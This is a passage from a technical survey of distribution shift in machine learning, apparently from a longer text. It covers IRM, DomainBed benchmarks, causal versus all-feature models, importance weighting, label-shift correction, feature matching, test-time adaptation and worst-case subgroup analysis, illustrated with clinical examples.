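The penalty is zero in a setting if multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss there. A network that relies on pasture is penalized in both collections. Its confidence suits their average, so larger outputs would reduce the loss in the 90% collection and smaller ones would reduce it in the 80% collection. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

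Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an artificial task with two classes, the digits 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training setting and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test setting. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training settings and 17.1% in the test setting. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey images.

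### Relations that only look invariant

A relation can be the same in every training setting by coincidence. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data that mix invariant features with environmental ones, whose relation to the label changes between settings. They showed that when everything is linear and each setting has unlimited examples, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features only if there are more training settings than environmental features, special cases aside.

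For example, suppose X-rays contain two environmental features, A and B, with the same spread at every hospital. Among ill patients, A averages 1 and B averages 2 at one hospital, and A averages 2 and B averages 1 at another. Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign. The sum A + B then averages 3 among the ill and −3 among the healthy at both hospitals. It satisfies the IRM constraint, and using it lowers the loss. At a third hospital, where A and B both average −1 among the ill, the sum averages −2 for these patients, so a model relying on it would tend to classify them as healthy. Real images may have thousands of environmental features, while most collections have only a few settings.

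With non-linear models, even many training settings are not enough for IRM to work reliably in new ones unless they roughly cover the possible settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so the penalty barely distinguishes it from a truly invariant predictor. In a sufficiently different setting, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary model, and if the environmental relations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong on nearly every input. The proof does not show that training would find such a predictor, but it does show that a low penalty does not guarantee accuracy in the distant settings for which IRM was designed.

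### DomainBed

Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then built DomainBed, a shared test of nine training methods on seven image collections (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They held out each setting in turn, trained on the others, tried 20 combinations of tuning choices per method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Average accuracy in the hidden settings was 67.0% for ordinary training and 66.0% for IRM. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across settings, did best at 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with a weak baseline.

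The results also depended on how the researchers tuned each method. In real use, practitioners have to choose λ without labelled examples from the new setting. The table gives accuracy under three ways of tuning. Each Colored MNIST figure is the average of three results, one with each setting hidden.

| Data used for tuning | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
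|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training settings | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training setting held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the hidden setting | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

When colour predicts the label in the training settings, networks that use colour also score better on held-out images from those settings, so tuning on those images tends to select against invariance. IRM did much better on Colored MNIST when the researchers tuned it on images from the hidden setting, but a developer who has such images no longer faces the original problem. The gain was also limited to this artificial task. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ordinary training, even when tuned this way.

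### Benchmarks up to 2026

Some newer methods beat ordinary training, though not by much. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training scored 83.8%, IRM 81.1%, and the best method, GMoE, 87.3%. GMoE divides the work among several specialised subnetworks, so its gain may not come from invariance, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training on sketches. The baseline is also uncertain, because ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed. That is 1.9 points higher, more than half of GMoE's 3.5-point gain.

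The results are similar outside photography. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard remedies on detectors of malicious prompts to language models. One detector's accuracy was 8.4 points lower on unfamiliar datasets, and the remedies changed accuracy on those datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

One possible reason is that the penalties make models fit their training data less well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that this poorer fit can reduce accuracy in the new setting by more than the added stability improves it, and proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss.

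### Intensive care across years

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, treated periods of time as settings. Using records of about 39,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, they trained networks on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training with IRM, with three methods that match features across periods, and with one that gives more weight to the period with the largest error.

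The shift was large enough to matter, lowering AUROC by as much as 0.090 for a sepsis model trained only on 2008–2010 data. Yet the special methods did only slightly better or slightly worse than ordinary training on the same years. Newer data helped much more. At a risk threshold of 10%, the 2008–2010 sepsis model detected 57% of cases in 2017–2019 with a specificity of 64%. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 data detected 76%, and a feature-matching method that also used unlabelled data from 1,500 patients in the new period detected 75%, both with a specificity of 68%.

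Tuning mostly selected small penalties that had little effect on training, as expected from DomainBed. Guo and colleagues also tried larger penalties, but these did not help either, so poor tuning alone does not explain the result. The study covers one hospital, and its records give dates only to within three years.

### Causal features on 16 tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the features instead of a special training method. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into familiar and new settings. They sorted each task's features using published research and medical advice. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the label and is hard to see as an effect of it, and "arguably causal" if it plausibly affects the label,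 even if the label may also affect it.

One task was to predict diabetes in racial groups missing from the training data. Four of the 25 features counted as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A broader set of 17 arguably causal features also included others such as obesity and diet. Hypertension and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, within statistical error, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new settings, followed by models with the arguably causal features. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Causal features also didn't make accuracy more stable. Accuracy fell significantly less in the new setting with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. It fell less with causal features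 in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal model always predicted the most common outcome.

On the eight tasks with enough training settings to run IRM and four related methods, none of these methods improved on an ordinary model using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation. If the settings are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others, so a model should use everything that helps it approach that classifier. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as under covariate shift with the same support, but not for reweighting in general. For example, if a disease becomes less common, the best guess after a positive test can change from "ill" to "healthy".

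### Were the shifts too mild?

Defenders of invariance can reply that these tests did not change the settings enough. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much change it can take. A feature X₁ causes the label Y, which in turn causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The regression on X₁ alone is the only one with the same coefficients for every σ². But when σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for a regression on both features. The variance of the noise in X₂ would have to rise from 1 to more than 12 before the invariant regression did better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features were the most accurate choice only after a strong shift.

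There is evidence that the standard image tests are too easy. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that older collections cover a narrow range of shifts. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the settings within standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests that large models' pretraining data may already include such images.

The mildness of the shifts is not the full explanation, though, since the sepsis shift in the Boston data was substantial. Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the label in five tasks. In two of these, models that used only those effects did extremely badly in the new setting. Yet adding the same effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks.

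Researchers can test this reply by measuring the size of a shift and checking whether invariance helps more as it grows. Subbaswamy and colleagues did so in their sepsis study, but with a simulated change in the policy for ordering tests. Stable models performed better once the policy had changed enough. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods should now find real datasets where the methods succeed.

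### Missing or misjudged causes

The theory requires a model to use all direct causes of the label, and Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably misclassified some features. They therefore removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat using all the features. The exception was in predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new setting without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so this result does not support using only causal features.

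These checks make it unlikely that a single mistake explains the result, but they cannot rule out several mistakes at once. Two of the intensive-care tasks have 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as causal. The 500 random subsets are a tiny share of the possible ones. Selecting among recorded features also cannot make up for an unrecorded cause.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that using all features works because causes often go unrecorded. In the aspirin example, 30% of patients smoke, the records do not show who, and the cancer rate is 9.5%. At a hospital where 60% smoke, the rate would be 14%, so a model that predicts 9.5% for everyone would underestimate it. Stained teeth do not cause cancer, but if they reveal exactly who smokes, a model that uses them predicts the right rate whatever the share of smokers, though they would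 help less if they were a less reliable sign of smoking.

In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rose with a feature within each setting, but an unrecorded cause made it appear to fall in the pooled data. Ordinary regression and IRM both learned that the label falls as the feature rises. Giving the model summary statistics for each setting, such as the feature's mean, corrected the direction, and adding a feature related to the unrecorded cause further improved accuracy in new settings. So the reply that the causal features were incomplete may well be right, but it supports using more features, including non-causal ones.

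The results also provide little evidence about the surgery estimator. Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets chosen by causal role, whereas a stable predictor can use an effect of the label if the mechanism producing that effect does not change.

### Worst case and average accuracy

Invariance was meant to protect against the worst case. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimize the maximum risk over all possible settings, including unobserved ones. If the features include every direct cause of the label and the label's mechanism never changes, a model that predicts the label from those causes achieves this goal however much the features change. DomainBed reports averages, and Nastl and Hardt tested one new setting per task, so neither study measures the worst case over many settings.

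No benchmark can fully test a guarantee about every possible setting, but researchers can report the worst result over many real settings alongside the average. They can also test whether the label's relation to its supposed causes is constant. Nastl and Hardt doubt that it usually is constant. They cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A drop in a causal model's accuracy does not by itself show that the relation has changed, because the new setting may contain harder cases.

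Deciding how much average accuracy to give up for protection against a rare failure requires a value judgement. But giving up accuracy should provide some protection, and in these studies the causal models usually lost accuracy without becoming more stable.

### Choosing a method from the cause of the shift

Butler and colleagues argue in their 2026 framework that no single algorithm can handle every shift, and that developers should choose a method case by case:

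1. Define the label, the available inputs and the settings where people will use the model.
2. Draw a causal graph and mark what may differ between settings.
3. Check whether enough stable information remains, and whether the model can receive data from the new setting.
4. Choose a method that suits the answers, such as dropping features, editing training images, reweighting examples or IRM.

In one case, Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years. Some clinics prescribe the drug donepezil at the first symptoms, while others wait until symptoms are advanced, so a prescription at those clinics is a warning sign. Without data from the new clinic, they would drop the prescription and rely on a biomarker. With such data, they would keep it and reweight the examples. They would also consider keeping it if a stress test suggested that the loss of accuracy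 would be small.

In another case, the hospital's admission policy creates a false relation between asthma and heart failure. Suppose that each affects 10% of people independently, and that a hospital admits everyone with either condition and 10% of everyone else. Among admitted patients, 10% of those with asthma have heart failure, compared with 53% of those without it, so asthma looks protective. IRM could miss this problem if all the training hospitals had the same admission policy. Counting each admitted patient with neither condition ten times restores the true rate of 10% in both groups, but this requires knowing what share of people the hospital turned away, which may not be in its own records.

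The framework fits the evidence better than a general preference for causal features, since it lets developers keep an unstable feature when the expected shift is weak. Developers must still draw the right graph and judge the size of a shift they have not seen. Butler and colleagues worked through their cases on paper and did not compare the resulting models with ordinary ones, so there is no evidence yet that choosing a method this way improves accuracy.

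## Correcting a model with data from the new setting

A team can use unlabelled inputs from the new setting to adjust the model, but only by assuming that some part of the data-generating process has stayed the same. The team cannot confirm this assumption from the inputs alone, for the same reasons that limit label-free estimates of accuracy. A correction that suits one kind of shift can make predictions worse under another.

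### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's proposal to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target rests on a short identity. For any function g of the input,

E_P[(q(X)/p(X)) g(X)] = ∫ g(x) (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx

= ∫ g(x) q(x) dx = E_Q[g(X)].

If p and q are the source and target input densities, weighting each source example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x) makes the source average equal the target average in expectation. Under covariate shift, the expected loss at a given input is the same in both settings, so a team can estimate the target risk as (1/n) Σ w(x_i) L(y_i, f(x_i)) and train the model to minimise it. The source support must cover the target support, because weighting cannot make up for inputs that never occur in the source.

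Weighting matters most for models too simple to fit all the data. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move the errors to regions that are rare in the target. A model that can follow the whole curve needs no weights if it has enough data.

A team can estimate the weights as WATCH does, with a classifier that tells target inputs from source inputs. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, Sontag gives the weight as

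w(x) = [c(x)/(1 − c(x))] × (number of source inputs / number of target inputs).

With equal samples, a c(x) of 80% gives a weight of 4, and 99.5% gives a weight of 199.

One such weight can dominate an estimate. Suppose a rare type of scan makes up 0.1% of the source and 20% of the target. Each of these scans gets a weight of 200, and every other scan gets 0.8. A sample of 1,000 source scans contains one rare scan on average. If it contains exactly one, the estimated error rate changes by 20 percentage points depending on whether the model gets that scan right. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate leaves out a fifth of the target. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of the information left after weighting. With one rare scan, it is about 25 instead of 1,000. Capping the weights reduces the noise, but the weighted average then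 no longer matches the target.

Large differences between settings are common in medical records. In an example from Sontag's lecture, a classifier distinguished wound-care records from 2013 from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.98. With so little overlap, a few of the earlier records would receive most of the weight.

Some extreme weights add noise without correcting anything. For example, if a dark border irrelevant to the diagnosis appears in 1% of source images and 50% of target images, the bordered source images get a weight of 50. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, propose learning a small set of features that predict the label, estimating the weights from those features alone, and then fitting the weighted model. Their bound on the excess risk shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+m)), where n is the sample size, β measures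 smoothness and m is the number of features. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with five features and 2⁵² times as much with 100.

Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of the method on six datasets, and the full version had the highest average accuracy. It depends on the learned features keeping all the information relevant to the label. If the features lose some of that information, the probability of a label given the features can differ between settings even under pure covariate shift.

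### Why weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases. In a ten-class test that imitated a correction for label shift, weighting improved accuracy at first, but the benefit disappeared with further training. A small replication project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached consistent results.

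Importance weights influence a simple model by affecting which training examples it gets wrong. A large network can get all of them right, so the weights cannot influence it in this way. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed this formally for a linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly. Ordinary training approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the copies do not move that boundary.

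Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. If z measures how confidently the model gets an example right, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z) for large z. A weight of 256 changes this to 256e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 5.5)), which is equivalent to lowering z by 5.5. As training continues, z grows and this fixed reduction becomes negligible. With a loss of 1/z, the same weight is equivalent to dividing z by 256, which matters however large z becomes.

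In image tests, losses of this second kind improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. But for the case they analyse in theory, Wang and colleagues recommend cubing the usual weights, so a class ten times rarer than the other gets a weight of 1,000 instead of 10. With cubed weights, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target risk, and getting an unbiased estimate was the original reason for weighting.

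Penalising large network parameters also restores some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and that nobody has a rule for setting that strength. These problems do not affect the use of weights to estimate a finished model's risk on held-out examples.

### Correcting for label shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the target's label frequencies from the model's own predictions. Suppose a diagnostic test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 26% of results at a new clinic are positive. If q is the prevalence there, then

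0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26,

so 0.8q = 0.16 and q = 20%. With more classes, the same step becomes a system of linear equations, w = C⁻¹μ. Here C_ij is the share of source examples with prediction i and label j, μ_i is the share of target inputs with prediction i, and w_j is the ratio of target to source frequency for label j.

The team can then multiply the model's probability for each label by w_j and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the prevalence was 2% at the old clinic and is 20% at the new one, w is 10 for illness and 0.82 for health. The estimated chance of illness after a positive result rises from 16% to 69%, which is correct for the new clinic. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model with these weights, but adjusting the probabilities avoids the problem that the weights' effect fades during training.

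The method requires label shift, an invertible matrix C, and that every label in the target also occur in the source. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one gives noisy estimates. With 1,000 target results and a known confusion matrix, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 1.7 percentage points for the test above and 7.8 points for a test with 60% sensitivity and specificity.

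The main alternative, a maximum-likelihood method, starts from the source label frequencies, computes each target case's label probabilities, averages them to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these two approaches as the state of the art for correcting an existing classifier. It adds that the maximum-likelihood method needs reasonably accurate probabilities, a condition later papers rarely mention.

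Both approaches can go badly wrong if the inputs typical of each label have also changed. Suppose the new clinic's equipment has lowered the test's specificity to 80%. The same 26% of positive results then implies

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26,

and the true prevalence is 8.6%, less than half the estimate of 20%. The true chance of illness after a positive result is 30%. The uncorrected figure of 16% is too low by 14 points, while the corrected figure of 69% is too high by 39, so the clinic would have been better off without the correction.

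*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) cites differences in hospital equipment as a reason the label-shift assumption is often too strong. Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check: weight the source inputs by the estimated label ratios, then measure their MMD from the target inputs. If label shift fully explains the change, only sampling error should remain. This check can work with full X-rays, where new equipment may leave visible traces, but not when the input is a single positive or negative result, because a prevalence of 20% reproduces the 26% exactly.

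### Matching features across settings

Other methods aim to remove the difference between settings from the model's features. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network turns inputs into features, and a second is trained on source examples to predict labels from those features. A third part is trained to classify the features as source or target, while the first is trained to make that classification fail. If the source and target features then have the same distribution, a label classifier that works on one should also work on the other.

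The usual justification is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out sampling error, it is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d + λ

for every classifier h in a set ℋ. To get ½d, take any two classifiers in ℋ, compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs, and find the pair for which these rates differ most. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) that any single classifier h* in ℋ can reach.

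The bound follows in three steps. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source. The source rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

A team can measure R_P(h) with source labels and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires target labels. Training reduces R_P(h) and feature matching reduces d, but λ can still grow during both.

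*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ grows as much as possible. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both settings, so λ = 0.

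Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier applied to these shifted inputs is right about a given value in one setting and wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

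Unlabelled data may not be enough to avoid such a match. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes two features that each classify the source perfectly and have the same distribution in both settings, although only one predicts the target labels. Matching can find the correct feature when the distribution of the misleading one changes between settings. In a variant of the example, the misleading feature is always zero in the target, so only the correct feature matches and the method chooses it.

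A difference in label frequencies causes errors even without such a coincidence. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, a classifier whose features have the same distribution in both settings must predict each label at the same rate in both. With pneumonia rates of 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, a classifier on perfectly matched features would flag the same share of images at both hospitals, so its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Calling every image healthy would give a total of 35.4, only slightly above that minimum.

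*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of these methods. It compared 13 of them on 560 pairs of source and target data covering images, text and tables. The inputs typical of each label differed between source and target, and the study also varied the label frequencies by different amounts. The methods often did better than an unadapted model when the label frequencies changed little, but almost all of them did worse when the frequencies changed severely.

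Two simple changes helped: balancing the classes during training, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing target labels, and estimating the target's label frequencies to adjust the final probabilities, as in label-shift correction. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when label frequencies changed greatly, and lowered it by less than half a point when the frequencies did not change. Label-shift estimates can thus be useful when their assumption holds only roughly, although no combination was consistently best. For text, an unadapted model with adjusted probabilities was the best choice overall.

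### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, without the source data. The simplest version changes only the normalization layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. It replaces the means and standard deviations stored from the source data with those of the current batch. This can undo a uniform change, such as brighter images, but it can also remove information about the label. If a feature averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, subtracting the batch mean leaves ill patients with an average of 0.98 when 2% of the batch is ill, but only 0.2 when 80% is.

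A method called TENT goes further and adjusts a few parameters to minimise the average entropy of the predictions,

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x).

Entropy is zero when the model gives one class all the probability, so minimising it makes the model more confident. The method assumes that the model's current predictions are mostly right and that making them more confident will improve them. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so a model that assigns every input to the same class with certainty also has the lowest possible entropy.

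A small invented example shows how a model can collapse into that state. A batch contains eight healthy patients, to whom the model gives a 27% chance of illness, and two ill patients, to whom it gives 73%. With a threshold of 50%, all ten predictions are correct. Suppose adaptation can change only one number, which the model adds to every patient's log-odds of illness. Lowering this number makes the model more confident about the eight healthy patients and at first less confident about the two ill ones. Total entropy falls because there are four times as many healthy patients, and it keeps falling until the model is almost certain that all ten are healthy. Accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, but a monitor based on confidence would not detect this.

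*RLSbench* tested both versions. Garg and colleagues found that the uncorrected methods could lose substantial accuracy when label frequencies changed severely, as the two examples suggest. But with balanced classes and adjusted probabilities, the methods were often the best under the most extreme changes. They also take little compute, so the results are more a reason to add those corrections than to avoid the methods.

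Another strategy is to prepare a model for drift before deployment. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version of the prior-fitted network TabPFN, was trained on artificial tables with gradually changing mechanisms. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared it with the standard version on the datasets they had used to test CALD. The table gives accuracy for some of the harmful shifts.

| Data | Standard, source | Standard, target | Drift-trained, source | Drift-trained, target |
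|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 90.4% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 10.6% |
| PACS images | 99.8% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and its re-creation | 79.5% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 59.2% |
| Tissue slides, ResNet-18 features | 92.3% | 84.0% | 92.1% | 87.0% |

Across all 15 comparisons, the drift-trained model's target accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average. It was 2.2 points lower on the eight harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful by the original criterion. On the forest data, the gap between source and target accuracy narrowed by 16 points, but mostly because source accuracy fell.

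Nguyen and colleagues explain that the model was trained on smooth drift over time, while their datasets contain abrupt changes, such as a move from one type of image to another. Their result does not show how the model handles the drift it was built for. It is also not a test of methods like TENT, because the drift-trained model does not adjust itself to the target inputs.

### Labelling a few hundred target cases

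With labels from the target, we can measure what we would otherwise have to assume about the shift. Suppose the clinic where 26% of test results are positive checks whether each of 300 randomly chosen patients is ill. About 78 of them will have tested positive, and the share of these who are ill estimates the chance of illness after a positive result. The table compares this method with the corrections that use no target labels, for a model from a clinic with 2% prevalence.

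| Chance of illness after a positive result | Only prevalence changed | Specificity also fell to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 69% | 30% |
| Correction for covariate shift | 16% | 16% |
| Correction for label shift | 69% | 69% |
| 300 random labels, with standard error | 69% ± 5 | 30% ± 5 |

The label-shift correction is exact in one case and badly wrong in the other, and the clinic cannot tell from its test results which case it is in. The answer from the 300 labels is slightly noisy but about right in both cases.

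This example requires estimating only one or two numbers. Three hundred cases are too few to retrain a large network from scratch, but they may be enough to refit its last layer or recalibrate its probabilities. A random sample of that size also contains few examples of anything rare. At 2% prevalence, it includes about six ill patients, so the team may need to label more suspicious-looking cases and weight them to correct for how it chose them.

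The old data can still help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine a small labelled target sample with a large source sample. A natural approach is to minimise

α × (average target loss) + (1 − α) × (average source loss).

Pooling 300 target cases with 10,000 source cases sets α at about 3%, so the target cases have little influence. The best value depends on how far the settings differ. Estimating a single number is a simpler problem that shows why. If the source estimate is off by b with negligible noise, and the target estimate has standard error s, the target estimate should get a weight of b²/(b² + s²). When s is 5 points, this weight is 14% if b is 2 points and 99% if b is 53 points. The team does not know b, so it must choose α by testing on target cases that it kept out of training.

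Sontag advises retraining on the most recent data under concept shift. The Boston intensive-care study by Guo and colleagues supports this, since adding newer years to the training data improved sepsis detection far more than special training methods did. In the wound-care example, a model trained only on the first two-thirds of 2013 predicted slow healing in the last third with an AUROC of 0.863. But that model had 29,000 training cases, and the Boston study also used thousands of patients, so neither shows how well retraining works with a few hundred labels.

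A retrained model also learns any faults in the new labels. If the old model's alerts led doctors to prevent the predicted outcomes, a new model trained on the records would learn to predict a low risk for similar patients, and doctors who trusted it might stop treating them.

A team that does not retrain its model can still use target labels to choose among corrections. In *RLSbench*, deciding when to stop training by target accuracy instead of source accuracy made a difference of about 2 percentage points for images and 8 for tabular data. Those results depend on having plenty of target labels. With only 100 labelled cases, a team could recognise a correction that lowered accuracy by 20 points, but could not reliably recognise one that raised it by 2.

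## Subgroups on which a model does worse

A model's overall accuracy can fall in a new setting even if its accuracy on each subgroup stays the same, because the mix of subgroups has changed. Suppose a model is right for 97.5% of patients without a certain condition and 50% of patients with it. If 5% of patients have the condition, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97.5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 95%. At a clinic where 40% have it, overall accuracy is about 79%.

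In general, if the target contains subgroup g with share β_g, and the people within each subgroup are the same as in the source, then

R_Q(f) = Σ_g β_g R_g(f),

where R_g is the risk in subgroup g. The shares add up to 1, so the target risk can never exceed the highest R_g. Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore the lowest accuracy that any change in the mix can produce. In the example it is 50%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call such a change in the mix a subpopulation shift.

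A developer can calculate worst-group accuracy only if the data show who belongs to which subgroup. If the records do not include the condition, patients who have it form a hidden subgroup, and the developer sees only the average accuracy of 95%.

### The worst-case subsample

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a way to find the part of an evaluation dataset on which a model does worst. The analyst chooses the size of this part, for example 20% of patients, and sorts the variables into three sets. The immutable variables Z, such as age and disease, must keep their distribution. The mutable variables W, such as whether a doctor ordered a test, may have a different distribution given Z. The remaining variables V, such as the test result, depend on W and Z in the same way as before. The joint distribution is P(V|W,Z) P(W|Z)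 P(Z), and only P(W|Z) changes.

For a subsample containing a share s of the patients, the worst-case risk is

R_s = max over h of (1/s) E_P[h(W,Z) μ(W,Z)], such that E_P[h(W,Z) | Z] = s.

Here μ(W,Z) is the average loss among patients with the same W and Z, and h(W,Z), between 0 and 1, is the proportion of those patients included in the subsample. The constraint requires the subsample to include the same share of patients at every value of Z, which keeps the distribution of Z fixed. If the search used individual losses instead of averages, it would simply select the patients on whom the model made mistakes.

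An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how this works.

| Patients | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 80 | 20% |
| Ill, not tested | 20 | 60% |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 30% |
| Healthy, not tested | 810 | 10% |

If illness is immutable and testing is mutable, the worst half must contain 50 ill and 450 healthy patients. It includes all 20 untested ill patients and all 90 tested healthy ones, and its error rate is 16.2%, compared with 13.6% overall. If illness were mutable too, the worst half would include all 100 ill patients, so its error rate would reflect both a change in testing and a doubling of the share of patients who are ill.

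With many features, few patients share the same values, so the analyst has to predict μ with a machine-learning model. A second model predicts the cut-off η(Z), the value of μ above which a patient enters the subsample. Putting these predictions straight into the formula gives a biased estimate, because flexible models smooth over extremes and improve only slowly with more data. The debiased estimator fits both models on one part of the data, applies them to the rest, and averages

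η̂ + (1/s) { max(μ̂ − η̂, 0) + 1[μ̂ ≥ η̂] (L − μ̂) },

where L is the patient's actual loss. For a patient in the subsample, the two μ̂ terms cancel and leave the actual loss. Errors in μ̂ therefore matter only through the choice of patients, and a wrong choice near the cut-off hardly changes the result. Under conditions on the two models, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, and the method gives valid confidence intervals.

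The researchers tried this on a sepsis model from the same hospital whose records they used to test the stable predictors. Doctors there ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Using only the first hospital's data, the researchers found the worst-case subsample with an ordering rate of 23%, which contained 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy on this subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of hospitals, both in the same network. Sepsis was also rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of how many cases the model missed.

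The subsamples also showed that the model would do badly at hospitals that order the test widely, where an order is a weaker sign of sepsis. A model built with the surgery estimator did better, and the difference was significant in subsamples of 10% or less.

### From a subsample to named subgroups

A worst-case subsample is only a list of patients. AFISP, a method from Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, turns it into short descriptions:

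1. Choose the characteristics that may define a subgroup, and find the worst-case subsample at a range of sizes.
2. Take the largest subsample on which performance falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Fit simple rules, such as "sepsis and anemia", that distinguish its patients from the others.
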